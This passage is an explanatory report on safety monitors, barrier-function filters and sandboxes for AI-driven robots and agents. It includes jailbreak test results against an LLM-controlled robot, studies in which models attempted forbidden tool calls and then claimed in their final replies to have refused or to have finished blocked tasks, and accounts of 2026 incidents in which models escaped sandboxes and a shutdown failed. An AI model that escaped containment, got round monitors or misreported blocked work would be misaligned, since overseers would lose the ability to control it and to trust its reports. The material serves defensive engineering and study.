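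The system also has to allow for faulty sensors. If a sensor gave a wrong reading of which way is up, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. So it does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed, which in software policies is called failing open. That makes sense with a competent pilot on board, but it would be less reassuring if an unverified model were flying.

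ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the approach into a standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to "complex functions" that have not gone through aviation's usual design checks, including machine learning. Around the complex function, the designer builds four parts:

- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing sensors with one another and with known physics.
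- A safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state.
- A recovery function supplies safe commands.
- A switch passes on commands from either the complex function or a recovery function, and always from exactly one of them.

These four parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The standard also defines two boundaries. The monitor switches to recovery when the aircraft reaches the inner one, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch over and complete the recovery. Designers must measure these delays, starting from the sensor.

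The protection covers only situations that the monitors can detect and the recovery functions can also handle. A drone that can detect another aircraft but has no manoeuvre for avoiding it is not protected against a collision with it.

ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. When it wrote the standard, no accepted official guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Following the standard could support an application but did not guarantee approval.

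### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it entirely. A car that intervened only with full braking would be unpleasant to ride in. Other filters adjust the command only as much as safety requires. Many of these use control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind.

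Let *x* be the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The engineer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every other. The filter then permits only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a*·*h*(*x*),

where *a* is a positive number that the engineer also chooses. When *h* is large, the machine is far from the limit and *h* may fall quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks too, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. Even if *h* falls as fast as the rule allows, it follows the curve *h*(0)·e^(−*at*), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

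*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form of the filter. If *u*ₚ is the proposed command, the filter issues the command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖²

among all the commands that the machine can carry out and that satisfy the condition on *h*. If the proposed command already satisfies it, the smallest possible change is zero and the command goes through untouched.

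The clinic's corridor makes a simple example. The robot can brake at 2 m/s², a person is standing 1.5 m ahead, and the clinic wants 0.5 m kept free, which leaves 1.0 m for stopping. A robot moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, so its speed may not exceed

√(2 × 2 × 1.0) = 2 m/s.

A function that measured only distance would not be enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will. Their barrier function for this case includes speed. With the robot's figures, and *d* for the distance to the person, it becomes

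*h* = 4(*d* − 0.5) − *v*².

If the robot accelerates at *u*, then *h* changes at a rate of −4*v* − 2*vu*. Putting this into the condition gives the largest acceleration the filter will allow, *u* ≤ −2 + *ah*/(2*v*). With *a* set to 2 per second and the person 1.5 m away, the limits are:

| Speed | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 3.00 | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.75 | −0.83 m/s² (moderate braking) |
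| 2.0 m/s | 0 | −2.0 m/s² (full braking) |

If the model commands an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s². The filter would leave a command of 0.5 m/s² unchanged. A smaller *a* makes the filter stricter. With *a* at 1, a robot moving at 1 m/s would already have to slow down.

The safe speed of 2 m/s is correct only if the brakes respond instantly, the sensor is accurate and the person stands still. If the robot takes a tenth of a second to start braking, the safe speed falls to about 1.8 m/s. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.3 m, a robot braking from 2 m/s will stop 0.2 m from the person instead of 0.5 m. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, they will collide while it is still moving at about 0.7 m/s. Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring the machine to stay safe under a range of conditions, but this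 makes it slower.

In the corridor example, full braking always satisfies the condition as long as *h* is at least 0, so the filter's calculation always has a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that, for some machines, the calculation can have no solution because safety conditions conflict with the limits of the motors or brakes. They derive tests that designers of some simpler systems can use to predict where this can happen.

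A filter can also keep a machine safe but stop it from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filtered systems that settle in the wrong place, repeat the same loop or drift away without limit. The clinic's robot might stop behind a parked trolley and stay there, even though it has room to drive around.

Specialists disagree about which approach gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, or rapid changes in the commands, with Simplex switching, and recommend filters to avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the drawbacks of filters and presents Simplex as a better fit for machines with little computing power. Which method is smoother probably depends on the machine and on how carefully engineers tune either one.

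### Robots that take orders from a language model

Barrier functions work with distances and speeds, while a language model usually gives a robot broader instructions, such as "go to the loading bay". Whether that instruction is safe depends on what is there. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard, which checks plans made up of such instructions.

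Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules in ordinary language. The researchers used three: respect privacy, don't hurt anyone and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot explores, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A second language model uses the rules and the map to write exact restrictions, such as never going to a particular part of a room. It writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must or must not happen over time.

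Ordinary software then checks each action in the proposed plan. If the plan satisfies every restriction, the robot may carry it out. If not, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the resulting plan always meets the restrictions, whatever the first model proposed. The proof does not cover whether the second model wrote the right restrictions.

The second model never receives the user's request, because Ravichandran and colleagues were worried about users who jailbreak the robot by wording a request so that the robot's model acts against its safety training. Sapien's rule-writing model does receive the request, because its designers expected attacks to come from the data instead.

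The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and running into a person. Each attack had 210 simulated trials. The table shows how often the robot carried out an unsafe plan.

| How the user made the request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With a jailbreak that software developed against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
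| With a jailbreak that software developed against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the guard's map and restrictions | – | 5.2% |

In tests on a real wheeled robot, jailbreaks generated by software succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. Those tests included only 35 harmful requests, so even if the requests were independent, the true success rate of the jailbreaks with RoboGuard could be as high as about 8%. The robot completed all ten kinds of safe task with or without the guard.

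The study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the planner and the guard. A newer planner might refuse more of the jailbreaks, and a newer guard might write better restrictions. When the researchers stopped the guard from working through the rules step by step, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable restrictions. In some trials, for example, RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. RoboGuard also depends on the map. When a user told the robot to find a person and run into them, RoboGuard at first let the robot explore, because the map had nobody on it. It added a restriction once the robot had found someone. If the robot's camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added the restriction.

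A guard like this is also too slow to replace a safety controller, because each check needs an answer from a language model. If that takes one second, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 metres before the check finishes. RoboGuard can reject a plan to enter a crowded room, but a faster system has to stop the robot when a person steps out of a doorway.

### What the industrial robot standard requires

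The main reference for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, and its second part covers the robot as installed in a workplace.

The standard treats safety functions separately from the robot's ordinary control. It has clauses on emergency and protective stops, monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, keeping the robot away from people, and limiting its power and force. Other clauses cover how well safety functions must perform and how they detect their own faults. Safety functions don't always need separate hardware. ISO allows those that let people and robots work together to be built into the robot, a separate protective device, or both.

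The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The older standards also set one reliability level for all safety-related control, performance level d, category 3. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the safety function. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the new edition has largely dropped this blanket rule and lists a suitable level for each function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* instead describes the new edition as adding alternatives to the old minimum. One alternative requires fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous use.

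The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover. But the standard is for workplaces that are closed to the public and have only working adults present. The clinic's corridor has patients, so the clinic would need to look for another standard.

### Safe movements, wrong acts

A robot can obey every limit on speed, distance and force and still do the wrong thing. The clinic's robot might carry one patient's medicines to another patient's room at a slow walking pace, keeping half a metre from everyone it passes, and *h* would stay above zero the whole way. A robot blocking an emergency exit would count as even safer by these measures because it isn't moving.

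Sha explains his approach with the example of a pump that gives a patient more painkiller after major surgery when the patient presses a button. The pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses the button, and a limit on the dose can achieve that. The limit would not reveal that a nurse had loaded the wrong drug or that a visitor was pressing the button.

ISO applies similar reasoning to robots that work alongside people. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the robot's task. For example, an arm that moves slowly enough to be safe while holding a sponge may be dangerous while holding a scalpel.

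Exact rules at a higher level can catch some of these mistakes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with a monitor at each layer of control, from keeping the aircraft stable to following its route and choosing its tasks. The clinic could similarly have software compare the label on each tray with the patient assigned to the room before the robot sets off. This check doesn't need to be fast, because the delivery can be delayed.

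Limits can also conflict, as when a drone can avoid hitting the ground only by flying into a forbidden area. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it avoids the ground and may enter the forbidden area. The engineers have to decide before the flight whether that is acceptable, which depends on why the area is forbidden.

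## Can the model be replaced while the rules stay the same?

Sha and colleagues built the Simplex architecture so that factories could upgrade a complex controller while keeping the simple one that guarded it. The clinic may want to do the same with its reminder agent, because a newer model might write clearer messages or cost less. If the rules exist only in a prompt, changing the model is risky, because models differ widely in how well they follow the same text. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test of several models whose prompts contained the same company rules but lacked some of the facts needed to apply them. GPT-5.4 nano still broke the rules in 51 of 60 risky cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15 of 60.

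### What the monitor receives

When the agent proposes a reminder, the clinic's monitor receives an identity (the reminder agent), an action (send) and arguments (patient 4411 and the text). None of these depends on which model wrote the call. Different developers' models write tool calls in different formats, so the harness first converts them to one form. The same call would then get the same answer whether it came from Claude or GPT. This let Millstone and colleagues test OBPE with four models.

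The monitor also needs a source of facts other than the model. Suppose a rule allows a reminder only after the agent has looked up the appointment. If the monitor relied on the model to report the lookup, its decisions would depend on the accuracy of the model's reports. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes its facts only from real tool results and from what users type.

Researchers converted an airline's customer service policy into exact rules and tested two models with those rules enforced. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% with Gemma 4 26B and from 86.9% to 7.1% with Llama 3.3 70B. The 7.1% figure is imprecise because it represents 2 calls out of 28, but the same rules clearly reduced violations with both models.

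### Mechanism and policy

The idea of separating mechanisms, which carry out decisions, from policies, which determine what to decide, comes from operating systems. Per Brinch Hansen had already argued for it when Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, described a kernel for a machine made of up to 16 minicomputers. They wanted the machine to run several different operating systems at once, and thought existing systems were hard to adapt because designers had mixed mechanisms with policies.

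HYDRA's designers wrote that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy." Before a program could use a file, HYDRA's kernel checked that the program held a capability with the right kind of access. The kernel had no concept of a file's owner. Ownership suits some security policies, but building it into the kernel would have ruled out others.

HYDRA's kernel checked which capabilities a program held, regardless of how the program worked. Rules enforced from outside an agent's model likewise don't depend on how the model works. The main difference is that a programmer can read a new program's code, but the clinic can learn how a new model behaves only by testing it.

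### Three designs

*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a processor that its maker keeps replacing with a different design. The paper's proposed system, ArbiterOS, puts every detail specific to one model into replaceable parts called bindings. Each binding contains the prompt template or function for one step of the agent's work and defines the exact form of that step's input and output. The paper compares a binding to a device driver, the software that lets an operating system work with a particular piece of hardware.

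The policy in ArbiterOS refers only to types of step, so a rule that every payment must follow a successful check of the transaction limit applies whichever model is running. When a new model comes out, developers write new bindings and run the agent on a "golden dataset" of test cases. Experts write the first cases, and developers add one whenever the agent fails significantly in use. A binding can reject output in the wrong form, but an attacker may still get a harmful value into a valid field, so ArbiterOS needs separate checks on content.

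The 2025 paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of a follow-up design called Arbiter-K. They tested it on recordings of successful attacks on GPT-4o and three Claude models from 2024 and 2025. In each recording, the prototype had to either block or allow a dangerous step. Added to the agent framework OpenClaw, it blocked 1,779 of 1,914 such steps (93%), while OpenClaw's own rules blocked 118 (6%). It also increased the number of harmless steps blocked from 22 to 35 out of 312.

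A recorded model can't respond to a refusal by trying another route, so the test shows only that one set of rules can judge calls from several models. Moving the prototype to a second framework, NanoBot, took more work. The researchers wrote a separate parser for each framework's tools, and left 118 of the 312 harmless cases out of the comparison because NanoBot didn't support the tools those cases used.

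IBM's agent CUGA has a policy system that adds rules without retraining the model. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe its five parts:

- An Intent Guard can reject a request before the model receives it.
- A Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt.
- A Tool Guide adds advice to the descriptions of tools.
- Tool Approval pauses the agent before it uses a sensitive tool and waits for a person to agree.
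- An Output Formatter puts the final answer into the required form.

They tested the system with three models on 27 customer-care tasks for a health insurer and 26 office tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly.

| Model | Insurance, without policies | Insurance, with policies | Office, without policies | Office, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 49.2% | 82.3% |
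| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 50.0% | 68.5% |

All three models completed more tasks, but the benchmarks did not measure whether they broke rules. Much of the help they received was advice, such as a warning that a certain service often failed. A Playbook or Tool Guide works only if the model follows it, which may be one reason the gains ranged from 15 to 38 points. Only the Intent Guard and Tool Approval can stop an action. If a request matches several Intent Guards written in ordinary language, a model chooses which one to apply, so replacing that model could change the outcome.

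NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs open or closed models with the customer's choice of agent and harness. NVIDIA says the design separates the agent's behaviour, the definition of the policy and its enforcement. Customers can also put OpenShell around finished products such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose own guardrails, according to NVIDIA, are inside the agent. These product descriptions include no test results for different models. It is easy to believe that limits on files and networks stay the same when the model changes, because Linux will refuse to open a forbidden file whichever model wrote the command.

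### One set of rules, six models

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested the same rules on six models. It covered six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, with five or six rules for each. In every field, the models received seven kinds of request for forbidden data, most of them using a known jailbreak technique. The system prompt was neutral, urged caution, or encouraged the model to use its tools. The rules were switched off, set only to record violations, or set to block them. Including some legitimate requests for comparison, the experiment produced 17,420 usable results.

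The table shows the share of trials with forbidden requests in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt urging caution | Prompt encouraging tool use | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
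| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

Adding a few sentences to the prompt changed these rates by 21 to 57 percentage points. Claude led largely because it made no tool calls in 74% of trials with the neutral prompt. Of the trials in which a model used a tool, only 11 to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model.

The models' final replies also didn't reliably show what they had done. Even when the prompt urged caution, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model refused in its final reply but had attempted a forbidden call. Some of these models may have made the call, seen the data and then declined to pass it on. That is better than revealing it, but without a monitor the data would already have left the database.

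Cartagena and Teixeira counted a leak when a model both attempted a forbidden call and included personal data in its reply. With the neutral prompt, blocking reduced leaks in all six models, from 6 points for Claude to 31 for GLM. It did not measurably reduce attempts at forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. The models received no information about the rules until a call failed, so there was little to discourage a first attempt.

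With the neutral prompt, GLM still leaked data in roughly a third of the runs with blocking. This estimate is based on its 57% average leak rate across runs with and without blocking, and the 31-point reduction from blocking. A blocked call returns no data, so the leaked data presumably came from calls that the rules allowed.

The rules needed no changes between models, but the remaining risk depends on the model as well as the rules. If the clinic switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.2 with a neutral prompt, the share of hostile requests that led to a forbidden attempt would rise from 20% to 69%. If its monitor failed to stop 1% of those attempts, about 2 out of 1,000 hostile requests would succeed with Claude and about 7 with GPT-5.2.

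All the data come from two days in February 2026, and developers have since released newer models, so the table is no longer a useful ranking. The result for the rules should stay valid for longer, because a rule that blocks a call does so regardless of which model made the call.

### What a new model can break

Different models may use the same permissions differently. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on simulated banking tasks in which planted text told the agent to pay an attacker. No money reached the attacker with either Gemma or Llama. But in 8 of 288 trials with Gemma and 11 of 140 with Llama, the agent sent the payment to someone the customer had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the policy permits payments to known recipients.

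A stronger model may also find gaps in the software around the rules. The attack test on Tether, for example, could reveal only the gaps that Gemini 3.8 Flash was able to find.

Models also differ in how they react to a blocked call. In preliminary observations, Cartagena and Teixeira saw some stop, while others tried again with different tools. A few reported finishing a task the rules had blocked. If the clinic's new model did that, the receptionist might believe that the reminders had reached patients when the monitor had blocked all of them.

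Replacing the model can also change the format of its output. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) rates broken formats as more likely than worse reasoning after an update, and easier for software to detect. A monitor that fails closed will refuse a call it can't read, so the likely result is missing reminders.

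If the new model comes with new tools, someone has to define each tool in the terms the monitor's rules use. For example, if the provider added a calendar tool, the clinic would have to keep it off until the monitor could identify whose appointment each call concerned.

A policy that relies on a model's judgment needs retesting if the operator changes that model. Yu and colleagues point to PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the conversation and checks each call that would change something. Its developers found that it performed worse with a different checking model. Changing the agent's model can matter too, since KNOX's privacy judge missed illegal disclosures with only one of the three agent models.

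Keeping the judge separate from the agent at least makes it easier to test. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard model that developers can train and evaluate without changing the agent, using a fixed set of test cases. Those cases should include calls from the new agent, because it may word its requests in ways that are new to the judge.

Evidence about the old model also goes out of date. After a swap, a regulator's check of a KNOX record will fail until the company declares the hash of the new weights. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline recorded from its approved behaviour. After an update, the old baseline could cause false alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage. The paper proposes suspending the agent, discarding the baseline and building a new one before the agent resumes.

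Smaller changes to a model matter too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns about adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. Fine-tuning for one task may change what the model refuses on other tasks, and combining several adapters may mean that each no longer runs under the conditions in which developers tested it.

### What to test again

The clinic can avoid repeating all its work if it changes only the model and keeps the same harness, tools and policy.

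| Part of the system | After changing the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solver checks and proofs about exact rules | Keep | They cover every possible call |
| Tests that forbidden files and sites are out of reach | Keep | The operating system and proxy apply the same limits |
| Attestation of the monitor and policy | Keep | The measured software is the same |
| Conversion of tool calls into the monitor's terms | Test again | The new model may use another format |
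| Model-based judges | Test again | They may handle the new agent's calls differently |
| Attack tests | Repeat | The new model may find other routes |
| Ordinary tasks | Repeat | The rules may block its way of working |
| Hashes of weights and records of normal behaviour | Replace | They describe the old model |

Changing providers usually means changing the policy. If the clinic moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, it would have to add a new address to the list of approved sites, then check and measure the policy again.

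For the repeated tests, the clinic can replay past requests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of cases whenever the provider or model version changes. The wording of the answers may differ, but testers should look for weaker refusals and new leaks. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of how much has changed,

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

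where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* of the system gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person.

If the clinic replayed 1,000 requests and 30 had a different outcome, *D* would be 0.03, and staff would have 30 cases to read. A change may be an improvement, for instance if the new model ignores a planted comment that the old one obeyed. If both models send a reminder but the new one gives the wrong time, *D* doesn't count the error, so the clinic has to check content separately. *RADE* also calls for a fresh set of requests, since the old set contains only situations the clinic has already met.

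A provider may also change a model without announcing it. In the comparison of Claude versions, a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security test the next. A single failure could be chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. The control tutorial recommends fixing the exact model version and recording it with every decision, but that won't reveal a change made under the same version name. The clinic would have to rerun its test cases regularly to catch such a change, even when it hasn't changed anything itself.

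## How well have the barriers held in use?

A sandbox that passes all its developers' tests can still fail in use, when users, attackers and newer models do things that nobody tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of such failures. Anthropic's covers two years of products for customers, up to May 2026, while OpenAI's covers models still in training or testing, which had fewer safeguards than its products.

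### What held at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, which attackers had been probing since long before agents existed, were dependable across its products. The faults it found were in the surrounding software it had written itself. Its engineers had partly expected this, and they spent their review time on the newer components before launching code execution in claude.ai.

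| Product | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | It processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project | It waits for the user's answer first |
| Claude Cowork | Its network proxy let data go to an outsider's account at an approved address | A new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token |
| Claude Cowork | Customers' security software could not see inside the virtual machine | Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards |

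Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three forms of a fault in Claude Code that let the program start work before the user could make the decision meant to protect them. This broke Anderson's rule that a monitor must always be invoked. Anthropic now advises developers to be as wary of opening a project or loading its settings as they would be of a request from the internet.

In this account, "dependable" means that Anthropic knew of no failures. That is encouraging for the standard parts, but the account ends in May, and more capable models tested virtual machines much harder over the summer.

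### What an approved address allows

Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its proxy had their address on the approved list. An outsider then showed that a user's files could be sent through that address to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed this because it was designed to check the destination, and the address was approved.

Because of that fault, Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission to use everything available there. Suppose the clinic's messaging company also stores files and lets customers set up automatic forwarding. A manager who approves the company's address to let the agent send reminders has also approved storage and forwarding. To permit only reminders, the clinic needs a check that identifies which function a request uses and whose account it is for.

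Anthropic's repair does this for its own service with a proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts requests to Anthropic and rejects any without the token issued for that session. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. But the proxy presumably wouldn't survive if the agent took full control of the machine. Only two of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic had already built would. The proxy also doesn't cover other approved sites, each of which would need its own check.

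When planted text causes an agent to send data to a permitted destination, logs are little help afterwards because they show a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### OpenAI's July incident and its response

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past their isolation during testing and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

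OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes gaps in the company's defences beyond the isolation. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed odd behaviour in late May, but the people handling the first security response in early July didn't know how serious it was.

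OpenAI made three main changes to its barriers:

- *Workload isolation*: jobs that run untrusted code, including code a model has written, get more isolated sandboxes. This extends to software that a model's output could compromise.
- *Network isolation*: if one job or supporting service is compromised, that alone should not open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- *Continuous testing*: OpenAI is investing in automated tests in which its own models run simulated attacks on the boundaries, and in better collection of security logs.

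The second change matters most if the barriers fail for different reasons. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same attempt about once in 10,000. If the same fault opens both, they will still fail together once in 100. Even one failure in 10,000 is poor protection against many agents that keep trying, so somebody also has to notice the attempts.

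OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. The monitors page researchers and security engineers directly. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants these shutdowns to be fully automatic.

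Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, because many of the agents had kept going on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Ordinary product safeguards would also have helped. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

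That is a large effect for measures that only influence a model, and it complicates the argument for relying on barriers. But a laboratory testing the worst a model can do has to remove those measures, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

OpenAI had other trouble that summer with a model built to work for long periods, and paused internal use of it. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions because, it explains, checking whether each action is allowed doesn't show what the sequence is leading to. Kaptein and colleagues had already argued for rules that depend on an agent's history for the same reason.

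### A second failure in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run, which was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, got through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

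The first assumption was wrong, and the second was right but didn't help much. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If this alert counted as one of the most severe, OpenAI's August rule would have given a person 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

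OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It was the second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight days after the breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The September failure still supports the practice, because OpenAI had written down its assumptions and could see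 at once which one hadn't held.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred for frontier models. The models now use a stored version of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026), *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The agent in September was already meant to be using a stored copy, so such a copy contains an agent only if no route to the real internet remains.

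OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how the company searched for such routes by having its strongest models attack its several layers of isolation. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is much better to discover these in a test than in a training run, but this was three months after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had been strengthening its isolation for most of that time. KSL adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just reported several new vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

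By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting sandboxes as one of several layers. Sandboxes contain models during research, internal use relies on alignment tests and close monitoring, and public products add safeguards that block misuse.

### Containment and authority

Better isolation would not have prevented every incident of 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the example of a personal agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent used its legitimate access to a booking system that let it change other people's reservations, so it did not have to escape from anything.

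CoSAI (2026) calls this a failure of authority, meaning that the agent was allowed to reach the system but had no right to do what it did there. A sandbox addresses failures of containment, in which an agent reaches a system that it shouldn't be able to reach. To address failures of authority, CoSAI wants each permission to specify whose record the agent may act on, what it may do and up to what limit, and wants a checker to test every action against those terms. An agent that hands work to another agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has.

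OBPE already works roughly this way when it narrows a request to certain records and fields, and so does the clinic's monitor when it blocks reminders to anyone without an appointment.

Failures of containment and failures of authority can be hard to separate. CoSAI counts two other incidents as failures of containment, but it also says that in most of its cases the agent used network access that somebody had given it, either on purpose or by misconfiguration. Whether such an agent broke out or overstepped its authority depends on what the operator meant to allow. The Cowork fault is also borderline. Anthropic fixed it in the network proxy, but Claude was allowed to contact the address involved, so it looks more like a failure of authority, and a stronger virtual machine alone would not have fixed it.

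### Can sandboxes keep up with the models?

People who trust sandboxes point out that running hostile code is an old problem. In *This Shit is Hard*, Moore gives the example of companies that build and test software for customers, whose business is running strangers' code on their own machines. Moore is the technical chief of Chainguard, a security company that has built an agent sandbox, so he has an interest in the argument, but the example is good. Anthropic likewise argues that agents still read files, open connections and start programs, and that mature tools can control all of these actions.

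Many of the failures also had ordinary causes. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green faults OpenAI's security staff, who he says rebuilt the affected server in July but left in a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. CoSAI describes a test in which some of nine leading models got through a sandbox because its builders had made a mistake that Linux's documentation had warned about for a decade. It also notes that Anthropic's safety roadmap, as of July, still listed restricting outgoing traffic to approved addresses as a goal. These incidents can't show that known security measures are inadequate if developers haven't yet put them in place.

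The opposing case is that even reasonably well-engineered barriers can fail. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester concluded that such a machine exposes too much software to attack, and that even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds to the exposure. OpenAI's October tests had a similar result with virtual machines that its engineers had hardened.

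These results weaken Anthropic's main reason for trusting standard parts. Years of attacks by people are good evidence that people won't easily find another flaw, but weaker evidence about a model that can search faster and try many more combinations. Anthropic says that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and in April 2026 it judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released.

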